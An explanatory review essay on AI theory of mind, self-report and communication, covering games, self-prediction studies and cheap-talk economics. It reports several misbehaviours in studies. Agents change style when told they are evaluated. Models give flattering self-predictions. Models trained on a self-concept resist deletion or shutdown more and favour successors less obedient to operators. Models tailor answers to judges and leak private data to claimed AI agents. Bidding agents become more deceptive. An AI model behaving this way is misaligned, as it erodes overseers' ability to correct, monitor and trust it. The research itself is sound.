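In its simplest form, the game Wavelength gives the speaker only one listener to predict. The speaker sees a target number on a scale between two opposites and gives a short clue, and the listener guesses the number. *On the Same Wavelength?* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gave models and people 100 such targets. For a target of 70 on a scale from hot (0) to cold (100), one person wrote "early winter", and the average guess was 76.3.

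As listeners, the best models guessed about as accurately as people. The researchers tested whether a model could also use this ability as a speaker. The model proposed 32 clues, estimated where an imagined listener would place each one, and favoured those it expected the listener to place near the target. The table shows the average distance between people's guesses and the target when Qwen3 32B gave the clues.

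| How the speaker chose the clue | Average error |
|---|---|
| **Qwen3, answering directly** | 15.5 |
| **Qwen3, reasoning first** | 14.2 |
| **Qwen3, answering directly, with an imagined listener** | 11.9 |
| **Qwen3, reasoning first, with an imagined listener** | 11.6 |
| **People** | 9.0 |

For a target of 60 on a scale from short to long, Qwen3's direct answer was "jeans", which people placed at 84.4. With the imagined listener, it chose "novella", which they placed at 49.0. If Qwen3 had already been making full use of its information about listeners, adding the imagined listener should have changed little. Evidently, it left some of that information unused when it answered without this step, even when it reasoned first.

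The imagined listener also differed somewhat from a human one. When Qwen3 was the guesser, its own best clues led to an average error of 6.8, compared with 9.9 for people's clues. When people guessed, the human clues worked better. The comparison somewhat favours people because the researchers collected several human clues for each target and kept the best.

### Speaking so that only some understand

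Subtext is meaning that a text implies without stating. It is harder to manage than an ordinary clue when the speaker wants one listener to understand it and another to miss it. *Beneath the Surface* (Ahuja, Li and Lampinen, 2026) tested this in three games with models from 2025.

| Game | What the speaker has to predict | How often it succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| **Visual Allusions** | Which clue to a picture will be understood by some of the other three players but not all | 23–40% of clues |
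| **Attuned** | Which clue will bring a teammate closer to a target on a scale than the opposing team | 29–37% of clues |
| **The Aesopian Author** | Which story a critic will connect with a banned topic while a censor thinks it harmless | 0.9–2.2 stories out of a possible ten |

In Visual Allusions, the models' clues usually failed because they were too clear. 59% of the clues from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 75% of those from GPT-5 were understood by every player. For a picture of a dragon with many heads, GPT-5 gave the clue "Too many heads of department". A clue scores when some but not all players guess the right card, so even a meaningless clue can do well. If three players each guessed at random among the three cards that weren't their own, the clue would score two-thirds of the time. The low scores are therefore good evidence that models are too literal, but a higher score would not necessarily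 show that a model had predicted its listeners.

In Attuned, teammates guessed closer than their opponents less than half the time, so the results give no sign that the clues favoured them. In The Aesopian Author, the critic could read all the author's earlier stories, while the censor had only a profile of the author and a record of its own past verdicts. GPT-5 did best, but it never succeeded when the profile described the author as disloyal. Its few successes came from texts such as dry official manuals, which the critic took as parody. The critic also sometimes found a banned meaning where there was none, in the work of a control author that wrote only in praise of the state. Ahuja and colleagues did not test people on any of these games, so we don't know how hard they are.

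In another version of Visual Allusions, two copies of the same model shared a set of short stories that the other players had not read. When the strongest models were told this, they gave 30–50% fewer obvious clues. For a picture of a turkey, Gemini 2.5 Pro alluded to a Thanksgiving dinner in one of the stories, which only its partner could recognise.

Ahuja and colleagues then tested what happened when two models had the same stories but nobody told them so.

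| | Told: clues alluding to the stories | Not told: clues alluding to the stories | Told: points as clue-giver | Not told: points as clue-giver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | 96% | 83% | 5.4 | 6.0 |
| **GPT-5** | 93% | 20% | 4.8 | 1.2 |

Gemini kept alluding to the stories and did no worse, but its written reasoning showed only 5% of the time that it was aware another player knew them. Written reasoning can leave out part of how a model reaches its answer, but the most likely explanation is that Gemini mentioned the stories because they were in its prompt, and its allusions happened to suit a partner who knew them.

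GPT-5 looks more like a speaker who considers what the listener knows. But the prompt with information about its partner also included a suggestion to allude to the stories, while the other prompt included a warning that players might not know them. GPT-5 may have just followed this advice.

### Changing register when observed

Speakers often become more formal when someone is assessing them. Covas and Hidalgo Toledo (2026), in *AI Knows When It's Being Watched*, looked for a similar change in groups of four agents built on GPT-5.2. Each group debated for ten rounds whether AI is conscious, and the researchers ran 20 debates under each of five descriptions of who was observing the agents. They measured vocabulary variety as the number of different words divided by the total, and compared the last round with the first.

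| What the prompt told the agents | Increase in variety | Average message length |
|---|---|---|
| **University researchers are observing and evaluating you** | 24.9% | 1,205 characters |
| **You are being observed and evaluated** | 24.2% | 1,208 |
| **An automated AI system is observing and evaluating you** | 22.2% | 1,201 |
| **Nobody is observing you** | 20.6% | 1,198 |
| **Researchers are your audience but are not evaluating you** | 17.7% | 1,239 |

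The agents made similar arguments under the different descriptions but organised them differently. Those that thought researchers were evaluating them often used numbered lists and bold headings, while those that thought nobody was observing them wrote more flowing prose.

Covas and Hidalgo Toledo conclude that models respond to evaluation, and more strongly when the evaluator is human. The vocabulary scores do not establish either point. Only the first and last rows of the table differed significantly, and both described human researchers, so the agents observed by an AI system did not differ significantly from any other group. A second run repeated four of the descriptions and produced almost the same averages, three of them identical to one decimal place. That is surprisingly close, since scores varied enough between debates that independent runs should usually differ by a point or two.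 The effect on length is clearer, although messages written for an audience were only about 3% longer.

### A listener model or a familiar cue?

Even a reliable change of register would have two possible explanations. The model may represent the observers, predict what they will think of different replies, and choose accordingly. Or it may have learned, from its original training text or from later training on human ratings, that formal writing tends to follow words such as "evaluated". Covas and Hidalgo Toledo acknowledge that their experiment cannot identify the cause.

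They did try to rule out the possibility that the agents were responding to individual words. The prompt that told agents nobody was observing them contained "observed", "monitored" and "evaluated", all negated. Variety increased by about four percentage points less with this prompt than under observation by researchers, but the difference was not statistically significant. Even a significant difference would have shown only that the model responded to the negation. A model could learn to write formally whenever it is being assessed without predicting what any assessor will think.

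A better control would keep the words and the goal the same while changing what each listener knows. In Visual Allusions, for example, the speaker could always try to make player 2 understand and player 3 not understand. One prompt would state that player 2 has read the stories and player 3 has not, and the other would swap the two numbers in that statement. Neither would suggest a strategy. A speaker with a listener model should allude to the stories in the first case and avoid them in the second. A speaker that alludes to the stories merely because they are in its prompt should do so about equally often in both.

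Researchers could also ask the model, in a separate conversation, how each player would interpret every clue it was considering. If the model uses a listener model to choose clues, its choices should follow these predictions even when the predictions are wrong. The models playing Alice in Decrypto did not behave this way. They gave hints and then predicted that Eve would decode them. But Lupu and colleagues asked for these predictions only after the models had given their hints, so they could not tell whether the models had ignored a prediction about Eve or had never made one.

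## What can a listener learn from what an AI says about itself?

Lupu and colleagues asked models what a listener would guess. Users more often ask a model about itself, such as whether it is sure of an answer or would ever lie to them. Its reply is evidence only if a different kind of system would have been less likely to give it. For the statement *u*, "I am honest", Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(\text{honest}\mid u)}{P(\text{dishonest}\mid u)}=\frac{P(\text{honest})}{P(\text{dishonest})}\times\frac{P(u\mid\text{honest})}{P(u\mid\text{dishonest})}$$

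Suppose half of all systems are honest. If 95% of the honest ones and 95% of the dishonest ones say "I am honest", the ratio of the two rates is 1, and the listener's probability that a system is honest stays at 0.50 after hearing it. If only 60% of the dishonest ones say it, the probability rises to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.60), or 0.61. In that case, the listener learns more when a system doesn't say it, because the probability then falls to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.40), or 0.11.

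A dishonest system that cares about its image has a reason to say "I am honest". A system with no information about its own honesty can also say it without trying to mislead, because it repeats what AI systems usually say. The listener learns nothing about the speaker from these words unless they depend on the facts about it.

### Messages that are about the sender

Informative self-reports are easiest to recognise in agents that have never read anyone else's. In *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI*, Wu and Xiao (2026) trained pairs of small neural networks that started with no language. They were inspired by Moody's argument about philosophical zombies, imaginary beings that behave as people do but have no experiences. Moody argued that a civilisation of zombies would never come up with the concept of consciousness, because they would have nothing to apply it to. If agents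 that had learned nothing from people developed a way of talking about themselves, they could not have copied it from us.

Each agent has a private number (0, 1 or 2), which it sees only at the first of ten steps. At every step it chooses two actions, one that depends on its own number and one that depends on its partner's. The correct second action is the remainder when the sum of its partner's number, a context number it can see and the step number is divided by 3. For example, if the partner's number is 2, the context number is 4 and the step is 3, the sum is 9 and the correct action is 0. At each step, the agent can also send one of six symbols or stay silent. The agents share a reward for choosing correctly.

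Agents got their partner's action right 91% of the time with messages, compared with a third of the time, which is chance, without them. The symbols carried far more information about the sender's number than about the partner's. Each pair had its own code, so messages from a speaker trained in a different pair didn't help on average and did harm in 51 of 90 combinations.

Wu and Xiao acknowledge that these results are unsurprising. The partner's number was the only thing an agent needed and couldn't see, so useful messages had to be about the sender. The more interesting result came from giving each agent a copy of its own last message, but substituting a random symbol for the copy a quarter of the time. When the copy was wrong, the sender became 12 percentage points more likely on average to speak at the next step, while its partner's behaviour hardly changed. The increase appeared in all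 ten pairs but was very small in some.

The sender seems to compare the copy with the symbol it chose. A simple classifier could read the chosen symbol from the network's memory every time, but it could read the symbol the channel transmitted only 75% of the time. That gap was inevitable, since the network chose its message before the channel could change it. A better test forced the channel to transmit a different symbol and return an accurate copy of it. The sender reacted by 14 points, the same as when only the copy was wrong, so it was not checking the copy against what the channel had sent.

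Wu and Xiao supplied the feedback, so the agents may have only learned to use it. To find out how much the agents had learned for themselves, the researchers trained new pairs with other kinds of feedback, then changed one symbol in it. The table shows how many percentage points the change added to an agent's chance of speaking next. The first figure is higher than the 12 points above because the researchers forced a mismatch here instead of waiting for one.

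| What the feedback contains | Agent's own symbol altered | Partner's symbol altered |
|---|---|---|
| **The agent's last message** | +23.1 | −0.1 |
| **Nothing** | 0.0 | −0.3 |
| **A message the agent sent in another episode** | 0.0 | +0.1 |
| **Both agents' last messages, unlabelled and in random order** | +23.5 | +7.0 |

All four groups communicated about equally well. Agents ignored feedback from another episode, although it looked statistically the same as the real feedback. In the last row, nothing indicated which message was an agent's own, yet the agent had learned to distinguish it and reacted much more to a change in it than to a change in other messages.

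The sender's reaction to an early mismatch also helped its partner. Its next message raised the partner's accuracy by 7.9 points compared with a symbol from another episode. The sender seldom corrected later mismatches, when the partner usually knew the number already. In another version, the sender's number sometimes changed partway through. In the four pairs where the researchers could distinguish the possibilities, the sender almost always sent the symbol for its new number rather than the one it had first planned to send.

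These agents therefore learned, without human text, to report their own states, to keep track of what they had meant to say and to correct it. But their self-reference is limited, as they have no symbol for "I". They don't need one because each agent has only one partner, whose messages arrive on a separate line. A sender can convey "my number is 2" with just a symbol for 2. If several agents shared an unlabelled line, they would also have to signal who was speaking.

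Wu and Xiao do not claim that the agents are conscious. They study self-reference because several theories of consciousness require some representation of oneself. On higher-order theories, for example, a state is conscious when one has a thought about oneself as being in that state. The agents meet at most a small part of this requirement. A thermostat also compares a reading with a target. The agents learned their targets, while a person sets the thermostat's, but where the mechanism came from doesn't settle whether having it feels like anything.

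### Asking a model what it would do

Language models learned "I" from billions of sentences in which people talk about themselves, so a model can produce a fluent self-description whether or not it is accurate. Wu and Xiao left language models out of their experiment for this reason. Learning the word from others is not a problem in itself, since children do too, but a listener needs to know whether what follows "I" depends on facts about the model.

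In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested this by asking models to predict their own behaviour. They used nine sets of tests, on topics such as bias, cheating at tasks and lying under pressure. To test sycophancy, for example, they measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer in each academic subject when the user disagreed. They then asked the model to predict each rate and correlated its predictions with the measured rates. They tested six smaller models and three leading ones (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro), running the leading models with and without reasoning.

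The table shows the average correlations. A correlation of 1 would mean that the predictions tracked the differences between situations perfectly, and 0 would mean that they were no help.

| What the models saw | Predictions about itself | Predictions about AI agents in general | Other models' predictions about themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A description of the situation** | +0.04 | +0.16 | +0.10 |
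| **The exact test questions** | +0.24 | +0.28 | +0.35 |

Seeing the questions helped, but asking the model about itself did not. The difference between +0.24 and +0.28 is small enough to be chance, and the models' self-predictions fitted other models' behaviour almost as well as their own (+0.25 against +0.27). A model shown its own record in other situations reached +0.19, while a separate model shown the same record reached +0.28. The average behaviour of the other models was the best predictor, at +0.53.

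Some predictions failed as the "I am honest" example would suggest. Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would never give in when a user disagreed, whatever the subject, and predicted the same for capable AI assistants in general. A listener could not tell from that answer which subjects the model was likely to give in on.

Self-predictions did poorly even on some agentic tests where almost all the reliable variation was specific to the model, so similarity between models can't explain all the poor results. It may help explain those on the test of factual ability, where mostly the same subjects were hard for all the models and there was fairly little to know about each one beyond what they have in common.

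The only consistent effect of asking a model about itself was a more flattering answer. Given only a description, models predicted rates of harmful behaviour 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. A listener could correct for this by adding 15 points to every answer, but would still not know in which situations harmful behaviour was more likely.

The study did not detect that the leading models were any better at predicting themselves, though it could not rule out a small improvement. Further training on a record of a model's own behaviour helped it predict that kind of behaviour, but also changed the behaviour, so the model was then partly describing how it had behaved before the training.

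Self-predictions may still contain some information specific to the model. Predictions made with the exact questions had a small correlation with behaviour (+0.12) after allowing for what the other models did. These results also don't fully separate a model's ignorance of its own behaviour from a reluctance to admit it. On one test of harmful tendencies, models flatly denied that they or any other named model would misbehave, but gave graded answers about AI agents in general. In either case, a listener does better to measure the behaviour, or to ask what AI agents in general would do, than to rely on a model's "I would not".

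### When a model may know more than an observer

People usually have privileged access to some of their own states. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which you can notice without watching yourself eat. A listener can use an accurate report however the speaker arrived at it, but privileged access would be a reason to ask the speaker rather than an observer.

An accurate self-report doesn't by itself show that a model has access to its own internal states. A language model's temperature setting controls how randomly it picks words, and one model could name its own temperature correctly after writing a sentence. But *In-Context Neurofeedback* shows that, whatever the setting, the model generally reported a high temperature when the prompt asked for a "crazy" sentence and a low one when it asked for a "factual" sentence. Another model that read the same prompt and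 sentence could guess the temperature just as well.

One result is more favourable to self-knowledge. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Binder and colleagues trained a model to predict its own responses to hypothetical situations. It did so more accurately than a second model trained on records of the first one's behaviour. But models' judgements about whether sentences are grammatical matched their own probabilities for those sentences no better than they matched other models' probabilities. Models' explanations of their reasoning were also unreliable. When researchers planted a hint about the answer, the models used it but mentioned it in only a minority of their written reasoning.

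Models can also sometimes describe a tendency that researchers have trained into them. According to *Asymmetric Communication* (2026), this suggests that models have privileged access to what they have learned. Long and Teplica cite a model trained on examples of risky economic choices. The examples never used the word "risk" or anything like it, but the model still described itself as risk-taking. A listener can learn from such a report because a model without the training would probably have said something else, and the model would not have produced the report by repeating a stock description of AI assistants.

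Perhaps the most direct test is to change a model's internal activity so that it represents a particular concept, then ask the model whether it notices anything. Models sometimes notice the change, but *Asymmetric Communication* calls the ability "highly unreliable and context-dependent". *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) argues that accurate answers alone often cannot establish introspection, and that researchers also need evidence that the behaviour and the report have a common cause inside the model.

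Blandfort and Pawar suggest that these findings might fit with their own because a model's response to one prompt depends on what happens inside it as it processes that prompt, so training can teach it to report some of this. The model's internal state at any single moment, however, does not represent how often it gives in across hundreds of conversations. If they are right, a listener has more reason to trust a model's account of what it would answer now than its account of what kind of system it is.

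### Knowing what one has missed

We might expect a model to do better with a simpler fact about itself, such as whether it has missed something. *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (Ackerman, 2026) tested 28 models with a game based on the Sally-Anne test. The model is on a team of two and watches people put objects into containers, move them, and enter and leave the room. It then learns which player must name the contents of a container. A correct answer earns that player's team a point. Before the player answers, the model can ask another player for information or give some, with a half-point penalty, or pass with no penalty.

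Suppose the model puts a stapler in the bag and leaves the room while its teammate stays. If the model must say what is in the bag, it should ask its teammate, who could have seen someone move the stapler. If the model instead stays until the end, it should pass.

When recent models answered without writing out their reasoning, they did as well as people at working out what a teammate knew, but no model did notably better than chance at judging when it might have missed something itself. When they could reason first, some reached the human level. Models that called themselves "I" in their reasoning did better than those that used "you", but models that used "I" very frequently often kept insisting that they knew the answer.

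Passing is more reasonable than this scoring implies. Asking loses the player half a point and helps only if the object has moved, so a player who thinks a move is less than 50% likely should pass. But Ackerman also asked six models directly what each player knew. They were right about the teammate 95.0% of the time but about themselves only 61.5% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 was right 98.3% of the time about the teammate and 52.5% about itself.

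Even in this comparison, the two cases differ in more than who was absent. When a teammate was mistaken, the model had read that someone moved the object in the teammate's absence. When the model itself was out of the room, the story could not describe what happened there, so the model had to allow for an event it had not read about. A fairer comparison would leave both players ignorant of whether anything had moved. The result still matters to a user who asks a model whether its information is current, because the model won't have read about the change that made it out of date.

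### A mirror test

In the mirror test for animals, an experimenter puts a mark where the animal can see it only in a mirror, such as on its forehead. Chimpanzees pass by touching the mark on their own bodies. In a version for language models, the model writes a word each turn and then sees two words, one its own and one from another source. The sources are labeled only "1" and "2", and the model has up to 20 turns to say which source it is.

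A model could pass by choosing an odd word and looking for it on the next turn, or by spelling out a message to itself over several turns. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning was nearly perfect when the other source was a list of words chosen by other models, but it mostly succeeded by recognising its own taste for words such as "kaleidoscope" and "luminescence". When the other source repeated Claude's words a turn or so later and then continued in the same style, Claude did no better than chance.

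GPT-5.4 had the opposite problem. It often chose excellent markers and then failed to recognise them. In one game, it wrote "sesquipedalian", "defenestration" and "zymoglyph", while the other source produced "Serendipity", "Aurora" and "Zenith". GPT-5.4 concluded that the second set was its own, partly because it thought it would normally choose a word like "Aurora". It relied on a general description of itself rather than on the evidence of what it had just been trying to do.

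### Changing what "I" refers to

When a person says "I will be here tomorrow", we know roughly what would make it true. When a language model says it, the meaning is less clear, because "I" might refer to a file of numerical weights, one running copy, a family of related models or something more abstract. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, tested what happens when a model is trained to identify as one of these.

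The researchers took five models with downloadable weights and trained a separate version of each model on each of five definitions of "I". Each version learned from 1,200 questions and answers about what it is and what would end it. From this material, the researchers removed anything that stated or implied a preference, an intention, a value judgement or a claim to consciousness. They then gave the models hypothetical choices. In one, a maintainer proposes to delete every copy of the model's weights and use different ones, with no effect on its work.

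The second column shows how much more often each version rejected a proposal to end the thing it had learned to call "I", compared with the original model. In the last column, the proposal is to shut the model down and give its work to an identical copy. The original models approved this proposal 47% of the time.

| What "I" refers to | Change in rejections (percentage points) | Says an identical copy is itself | Approves replacement by the copy |
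|---|---|---|---|
| **The weights** | +45 | 70% | 74% |
| **This running process** | +52 | 0% | 11% |
| **The model family** | +27 | 39% | 74% |
| **Its goal** | +8 | 80% | 95% |
| **Its preferences** | +24 | 83% | 84% |

The versions did not become more resistant to change in general. For proposals to end something other than the trained "I", average resistance fell in 14 of 20 cases. The definitions also affected choices about a more capable successor. The original models chose a successor that follows its human operator 96% of the time. The versions that identified with their family, goal or preferences did so 41–46% of the time, and chose to train the successor as a continuation of themselves about as often.

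A listener can't learn what a model is from its statement that it is its weights, because a little training could have made it say that it is a running process instead. But the statement can still help the listener predict the model's choices, since a model that says this is more likely to object to losing its weights. How well it predicts behaviour is uncertain, because the choices were answers to multiple-choice questions and no model could act on them. Hao and Ho have shown that one kind of statement predicts another, but Blandfort and Pawar give good reason not to assume that behaviour will follow.

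### Can models recognise who is speaking?

A speaker's style can reveal who it is, so a listener doesn't always need a self-description. In *Agent-to-Agent Theory of Mind*, Choi, Li and colleagues (2025) call the ability to identify and adapt to a conversational partner "interlocutor awareness". They showed models a single response, such as a solution to a maths problem or a summary of an article, and asked which family of models had written it. The models came from five families, including GPT, Claude and Llama.

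Models were better at identifying their own family than other families, and many recognised more than 90% of their own family's responses. But a model that always named its own family would recognise all of them. The researchers therefore mainly used the F1 score, which also penalises a model for claiming other families' responses. On maths problems, the GPT models scored 0.37 for their own family. If each family had written a fifth of the responses, a model that always answered "GPT" would have scored 0.33. So this result, at least, may reflect a habit of answering "GPT" more than recognition.

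Models correctly identified the family behind 33.8% of responses when the responding model was released before their training data ended, but only 14.9% when it was newer. Random guessing among the five families would give 20%. A model that meets a partner newer than its training data therefore has to rely largely on what it learns from a label, a search or the partner itself.

Models wrote differently when told their partner's name. In one experiment, a model explained maths problems to another, which then tried to solve them. When the first model was told which solver it was addressing, weaker solvers' accuracy improved by up to 10%, apparently because the explanations became more structured. Strong solvers barely improved. In another experiment, models wrote one answer after being told which model would judge it and another without being told. Most judges preferred the answers written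 for them, but tailoring worked less well on DeepSeek, even when DeepSeek wrote the answers.

Choi, Li and colleagues treat the second result as a risk, because a model that can tailor its writing to a known judge may look better than it is. They also tested whether models were better at getting past a target's safety training when they knew the target's name, and found no clear improvement.

### How a false description changes the exchange

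The labels in those experiments were true, but a listener responds to what it believes, so a false claim can also affect its response. If a strong solver said it was weak and the other model believed it, the solver would presumably receive the simpler explanation.

In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) had pairs of models play a sharing game for 20 rounds. In each round, each model received ten points and decided how many to put into a common pot. The game multiplied the pot by 1.6 and split it equally, so a model got back only 0.8 of each point it contributed, but both did better if both contributed. The researchers told some models that they were playing another AI agent and others that they were playing themselves. In the first two studies, the claim that they were playing themselves was always false.

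The lie changed how much the models contributed. With instructions to put the common good first, GPT-4o contributed 2.3 fewer points a round when told it was playing GPT-4o. When GPT-4o had neutral instructions and its partner, Claude Sonnet 4, had selfish ones, the lie raised GPT-4o's contributions by 2.1 points and Claude's by 3.0. But the effect depended heavily on the wording. The second study rephrased the instructions, stopped repeating them every round and no longer asked for reasons, and GPT-4o's increase of 2.1 points became a decrease of 0.8.

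A simple calculation shows why a claim of identity could matter. Suppose a player believes that its partner will make the same choice it does with probability *q*, and will otherwise contribute nothing. If the player contributes all ten points, it expects

$$16q+8(1-q)=8+8q$$

A player that contributes nothing keeps ten, so contributing is better when *q* is above 0.25. If a partner says "I am a copy of you" and this raises *q* from 0.20 to 0.30, the player's best choice changes from contributing nothing to contributing, whether or not the claim is true.

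On this account, the expected match between choices is what matters, and identity is only evidence of it. Za, Panos and Čuhel found this pattern across seven leading models and more than 200,000 decisions in *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*. Models cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices matched their own as with a copy whose choices matched. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* reports that information about a partner's similarity can lead models to cooperate, though models differ greatly in how they use it. It also found that models tend to rate other models as highly similar to themselves, which could make them too ready to believe claims of similarity.

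A false self-description can also matter outside games. *The Interlocutor Effect* (2026) reports that models reveal more personal data when the recipient is labelled as an AI agent than when it is labelled as a human. The proposed explanation is that human raters penalised models for disclosing such data in conversations with people, but the training included no similar conversations between agents. If so, a person might get more of someone else's private details by claiming to be an AI agent.

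## What happens when speaker and listener want different things?

Someone who falsely claims to be an AI agent gains nothing unless the listener believes the claim. If enough people make the claim falsely, a sensible listener will start to ignore it. Economists study this problem as cheap talk, meaning messages that are free to send, don't commit the speaker to anything, and can't be checked by the listener.

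### Reasons to believe a speaker

Suppose the seller of a used car knows whether it is sound or worn, and the buyer thinks the two equally likely. The buyer would gain 3 from buying a sound car and lose 1 from buying a worn one. The seller gains 1 from any sale, so if the buyer believed whatever she said, she would call a worn car sound. Sellers of both kinds of car therefore say "sound", and the buyer still thinks the chance that the car is sound is 0.50. He buys it because his expected gain is 1, but he would have done the same if she had said nothing.

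Now suppose that one car in five is dangerous, and that the rest are equally likely to be sound or worn. A dangerous car would lose the buyer 10, and the seller would lose too, because she would be liable for any accident. With no message to go on, the buyer expects

$$0.4\times3-0.4\times1-0.2\times10=-1.2$$

and walks away. But he can believe a seller who says "It's safe to drive", since she would not want to say this of a dangerous car. His expected gain rises to 1, and he buys. He still can't find out whether the car is worn, because on that point their interests conflict. Partly shared interests have allowed partial information.

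A seller could show the buyer that her car is sound by offering a warranty. If the warranty would cost her 0.2 in repairs on a sound car and 2 on a worn one, she will offer it to make a sale worth 1 only if the car is sound. The warranty is a costly signal, which works because it costs a dishonest speaker more than she would gain. The buyer would learn nothing from an expensive advertisement that cost both kinds of seller the same.

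Reputation can make cheap talk believable. Suppose a lie earns a dealer an extra 3 today but loses her 1 on every later deal. If she values each deal at 90% of the one before, the later losses add up to 9, which is more than the lie earns. At 70% they add up to about 2.3, so she does better to lie. Lying is also less risky if her customers are unlikely to find out, or if she can start again under another name.

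Real speakers are less calculating than these sellers. *A Dynamic Epistemic Logic with Lying and Theory of Mind Limitations* cites research showing that some people tell the truth and others lie regardless of the payoff, while listeners tend to assume they are hearing the truth. If a fifth of the sellers in the first example always told the truth, "sound" would raise the buyer's probability from 0.50 to 0.56. But people also lie when honesty would serve them better. In *Cooperation, Deception and Theory of Mind in a Cyclic Game*, Top, de Weerd and colleagues had one player announce a move before each round but did not require the player to make it. Players who kept to their announcements could score more points in less time, yet most lied.

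### A buyer that hides what it likes

Actions can also mislead. In *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences*, Alon, Schulz and colleagues (2023) simulated a buyer and a seller as interactive POMDPs, the planning framework described earlier. The buyer walks to either an apple or an orange and eats it. The seller watches and then sets a price for each fruit, and the buyer must buy one. The seller knows how far away each fruit was but not how much the buyer values it. The two values add up to 10, as do the two distances and the two prices.

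In a simplified version, neither side makes random mistakes. The apple is 1 step away and the orange 9 steps, and the buyer values the apple at 0.5 and the orange at 9.5. The orders below count attributed mental states as before, so they are one higher than the paper's labels.

- **Order-0 buyer:** It ignores the seller and takes the orange, which is worth 0.5 after the walk. The apple would be worth −0.5.
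- **Order-1 seller:** It infers that a buyer who walked 9 steps for an orange must value it at 9 or more, so it charges 9. The buyer pays and ends with a total of 1.
- **Order-2 buyer:** It foresees this and takes the apple at a small loss. The order-1 seller now thinks the apple could be worth anything from 1 to 10, and its best prices are 5.25 for the apple and 4.75 for the orange. The buyer gets its orange cheaply and ends with 4.25.
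- **Order-3 seller:** It realises that any buyer would take the apple here, so the choice tells it nothing. It charges 5 for each fruit, which leaves the buyer with 4.
- **Order-4 buyer:** It takes the apple again, because the sceptical seller would treat a long walk to the orange as proof of a strong preference and charge accordingly.

Scepticism stops the seller from being misled, but it doesn't restore the information lost to bluffing. In this example, the mutual information between the buyer's values and its first choice falls from 0.47 bits to zero once the buyer starts to bluff. The sceptical seller earns 5, compared with the 9 it earned from the naive buyer.

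Alon and colleagues found the same pattern when buyers sometimes chose at random. The order-2 buyer took an apple within two steps whatever it preferred. The order-3 seller ignored the choice of a very near fruit but treated the choice of the farther one as strong evidence of the buyer's preference. The order-4 buyer found only slight new tricks, mainly when the fruits were about equally far away. The agents maximised their own rewards, and nobody had programmed them to deceive or distrust. Alon and colleagues point out that deception required both theory of mind and a conflict of interests.

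### Seeing a trick that isn't there

A listener who is prepared for deception may meet a speaker who isn't deceiving anyone. *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2024) simulates this with 12 rounds of the ultimatum game. In each round, a sender offers a receiver a share of some money. If the receiver accepts, both keep their shares, and if it refuses, neither gets anything. The simplest senders are either reactive or random. A reactive sender starts by offering nothing, raises its offer after a refusal and lowers it after an acceptance. A random sender ignores the receiver's responses.

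An order-1 receiver works out which kind of sender it faces. It refuses a reactive sender's offers until they improve, but takes what it can get from a random one. An order-2 sender exploits this by pretending to be random. It opens with 10% to 40% of the money, which a reactive sender would be very unlikely to do, and then makes the smallest offers it can get away with. The receiver accepts them because it thinks refusing would be pointless. An order-3 receiver recognizes the pretense. It refuses low offers to pass itself off as a receiver with higher standards, and a sender that can offer more does so.

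This sophistication backfires against simpler senders. The order-3 receiver expects a sender to be either truly random or pretending to be. It needed five rounds on average to recognise a truly random sender, while the order-1 receiver needed two. The order-3 receiver lost more against a reactive sender, whose low opening offers don't fit the expected trick. The receiver therefore concludes that the sender is random and accepts most of its offers. Because the sender would improve its offers only after a refusal, the receiver never sees evidence of its mistake.

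Alon and colleagues propose this kind of over-reading as a possible mechanism for paranoia. The receiver's slowness to recognize a random sender resembles paranoia, but the more damaging mistake looks more like helplessness, since the receiver wrongly concludes that nothing it does will make a difference. Both mistakes arise because the receiver assumes that any strategic partner reasons exactly one level below it. Mu and colleagues' adaptive agents, which compared several possible depths of reasoning with their partner's behavior, might have avoided them.

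*ℵ-IPOMDP (2024)* suggests another remedy, which Alon explains in AIhub's *AI and Theory of Mind* (2026). An agent that keeps failing to predict its partner should stop modeling it and fall back on a simple rule of play. This can also protect a listener that reasons too shallowly to understand how someone is deceiving it, because the listener only needs to notice that something is wrong. In *A Causal Model of Theory of Mind in Conflict for Artificial Intelligence*, Gurney (2026) proposes that an agent decide whether to model its opponent at all, based on factors such as how complex the conflict is and whether each side knows something the other doesn't. Gurney has not yet tested the proposal in simulations.

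### Does deception make agents think deeper?

Competition might explain why theory of mind has several levels, if each level of deception calls for a deeper level of scepticism. Sarkadi's *An Arms Race in Theory-of-Mind* (2023) tested this idea in simulated societies containing deceivers and investigators, agents that try to expose deception. Both groups included agents with different levels of theory of mind, and more successful strategies spread. Investigators came to dominate deceivers only when they reasoned one level higher, which gave deceivers an incentive to go higher too. As a result, the two sides took turns dominating. Population size and learning from others also affected which strategies won.

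The simulation shows that deception can favour deeper reasoning, but Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau (2014), in *Theory of Mind*, found that evolution can favour limited depth even if deeper reasoning has no biological drawback. Deep reasoners could not fully exploit shallow ones, and cooperation favoured shallower reasoning.

Alon goes further than Sarkadi in the AIhub interview, saying that communication and coordination don't require much theory of mind and that deception drives its development. De Weerd and colleagues' tile game counts against the first claim, because speaker and listener had identical interests and second-order speakers still eliminated misunderstandings that simpler speakers could not.

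Competition can also produce deception without any sign of deeper reasoning. In *Evolving Deception (2026)*, language-model agents that revised their strategies to win bids became more deceptive, even when their instructions did not mention deception. Agents guided towards honesty could still win often, but they had to argue much more forcefully.

### Poker players that take notes

*Readable Minds* (Lin and Hou, 2026) examines whether language models form models of their opponents when playing poker, where bluffing is part of the game. Three copies of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 played 100 hands per session. Sessions varied in whether the players could keep notes between hands and whether they received advice on strategy. Each of the four combinations ran five times.

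Claude then graded the notes from 0 (nothing about opponents) to 5 (a model of what an opponent thinks of the player). A conditional prediction, such as "if a player checks after betting, they are probably weak", counts as level 3. The researchers also measured how often players' opening decisions followed a standard cautious strategy, and in how many hands a player bluffed because they predicted that a particular opponent would fold.

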